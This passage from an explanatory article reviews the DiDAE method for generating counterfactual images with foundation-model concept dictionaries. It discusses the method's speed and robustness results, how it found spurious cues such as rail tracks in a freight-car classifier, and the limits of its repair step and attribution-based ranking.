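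The dictionary can come from labelled concepts or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a long list of directions and describes each image with only a few of them. Either way, an edit takes one step and needs no gradient search. Bender, Kunz and colleagues claim that this makes DiDAE up to 2,000 times faster than the state of the art. That figure comes from the squares; the table shows a much smaller advantage on tissue. Robust flips are the percentage of original pictures whose most confidently reclassified counterfactual changes the decisions of both the classifier and its copy.

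| Dataset | Robust flips, DiDAE / SCE | Gain, DiDAE / SCE | Counterfactuals per second, DiDAE / SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 81.9 / 92.1 | 77.0 / 90.6 | 47.8 / 0.02 |
| Blond | 58.9 / 96.5 | 35.5 / 23.4 | 14.3 / 0.02 |
| Tissue | 58.3 / 43.0 | 35.0 / 22.2 | 0.35 / 0.02 |

SCE is still better on squares, where the features occupy different places. DiDAE has the higher gain on the other two datasets, but its gain on tissue varied by about 10 points between runs, and SCE was run only once on each.

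The evidence that DiDAE separates overlapping features is mixed. On faces, the diversity between two counterfactuals for the same picture was 71.8 per cent, compared with 22.8 for SCE. But DiDAE's dictionary for faces was built from CelebA's labels for blond hair and gender, the two features it was meant to separate, and the network that measured diversity was trained on the same labels. On tissue, where the dictionary came from a sparse autoencoder, diversity was only 7.9 per cent. The two edits still changed nearly the same thing, so DiDAE has not yet been shown to separate stain from tumour without labels.

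DiDAE also reduces the teacher's work because all edits along a direction should change the same concept. The teacher can judge a few examples and apply the verdict to the rest, much like rejecting a cluster of edits. With one verdict per direction instead of one per picture, the gain on squares stayed about the same (80.1 against 79.2), but the gain on blond hair fell from 32.7 to 20.9 because the directions were less cleanly separated.

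Bender, Kunz and colleagues tried deleting the spurious direction from the foundation model's representation, as P-ClArC does with a classifier's features. With a simple classifier built on the foundation model, the gain on squares was 53.4, compared with 84.7 for retraining on counterfactuals. They explain that the model spreads a concept over several directions, so deleting one leaves part of the concept in place.

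### Rail tracks and freight cars

Most of these tests used a cue that the researchers already knew about. To look for an unknown one, Bender, Kunz and colleagues took a classifier that distinguishes two kinds of railway vehicle, freight cars and passenger cars, in ordinary ImageNet photographs. They used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions and ranked them by their effect on the classifier:

1. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the amount of each concept in the image. A penalty called the lasso sets most of the weights to zero, which leaves a short list of candidates.
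2. For every photograph and candidate, calculate whether moving the concept to its limit would change the linear model's decision. Drop the edits that wouldn't.
3. Draw the remaining edits and give the pictures to the real classifier.
4. Count a "verified flip" if the classifier changes its decision and the foundation model confirms that the concept moved in the intended direction.
5. Rank the directions by their verified flips and show a person pairs of pictures from before and after the edit.

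The top direction was automatically named "bin", but the pictures showed that it changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Rail tracks came next with 40 verified flips, followed by graffiti. Other researchers had already reported graffiti as a spurious cue for freight cars, but the tracks were new. Choosing the most active direction in these photographs would have given "trains", which doesn't help tell the two classes apart.

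The pictures also showed that "tracks" meant a central view down a receding railway line. Many of the edited pictures contained no car, but the classifier still classified the empty track as a freight car.

The first author, acting as the teacher, marked the tracks as spurious. One round of CFKD then raised average accuracy across the groups (the two classes with and without tracks) from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. This removes about a fifth of the remaining error, but it rests on very few images. Before the repair, the classifier was wrong about one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting that one freight car would raise the average by 0.9 points, slightly more than the reported improvement. The example is therefore better evidence that the ranking can find a cue than that the repair works.

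If an edit turns a passenger car into an empty track, CFKD's rule is to add the edited image to the training data with the label "passenger car". This may weaken the classifier's link between tracks and freight cars, but the label is wrong. An automatic check removes images that look unlike the dataset, though it may miss some of these mislabeled ones.

A test with a planted cue gives clearer results. Bender, Kunz and colleagues selected training photographs so that fireboats had water jets and lifeboats did not. The water jet ranked first, with 92 verified flips, and the repair raised accuracy on images without a jet from 93.4 to 98.1 per cent. However, they had used the dictionary's water-jet direction to select the photographs, so they knew that the dictionary contained the cue.

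### Attribution in the ranking

DiDAE doesn't use heatmaps, but its ranking begins with a form of attribution. Step 1 resembles LIME, except that the linear model's inputs are concepts instead of patches of the image. In step 2, if $w$ is the gradient of the linear model with respect to $z$, an edit changes the model's score by

$$(c'_k - c_k)\,(w \cdot v_k)$$

This score is the size of a change multiplied by its effect on the output, as Eckstein and colleagues scored pixels in images of fly synapses. For a linear model, integrated gradients give the same number.

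DiDAE, by contrast, uses these scores only to choose what to test. In the fireboat example, a direction named "hertfordshire" changed the linear model's decision 309 times, more than any other direction except the water jet. Only four of those changes also flipped the real classifier's decision when it was run on the pictures. Someone who trusted the attribution alone would have taken "hertfordshire" for an important cue.

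Attribution can still cause DiDAE to miss a cue. If several directions are closely correlated, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and DiDAE generates no images for the dropped directions.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by the quality of its dictionary and image generator. A direction may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, and a verified flip confirms only that the direction's coefficient changed. Far fewer edits survive image generation on ImageNet than on faces or squares, and many of the surviving edits change the whole scene. The researchers suggest that photographs of such varied scenes may form separate clusters with no realistic images between them, but they haven't tested this.
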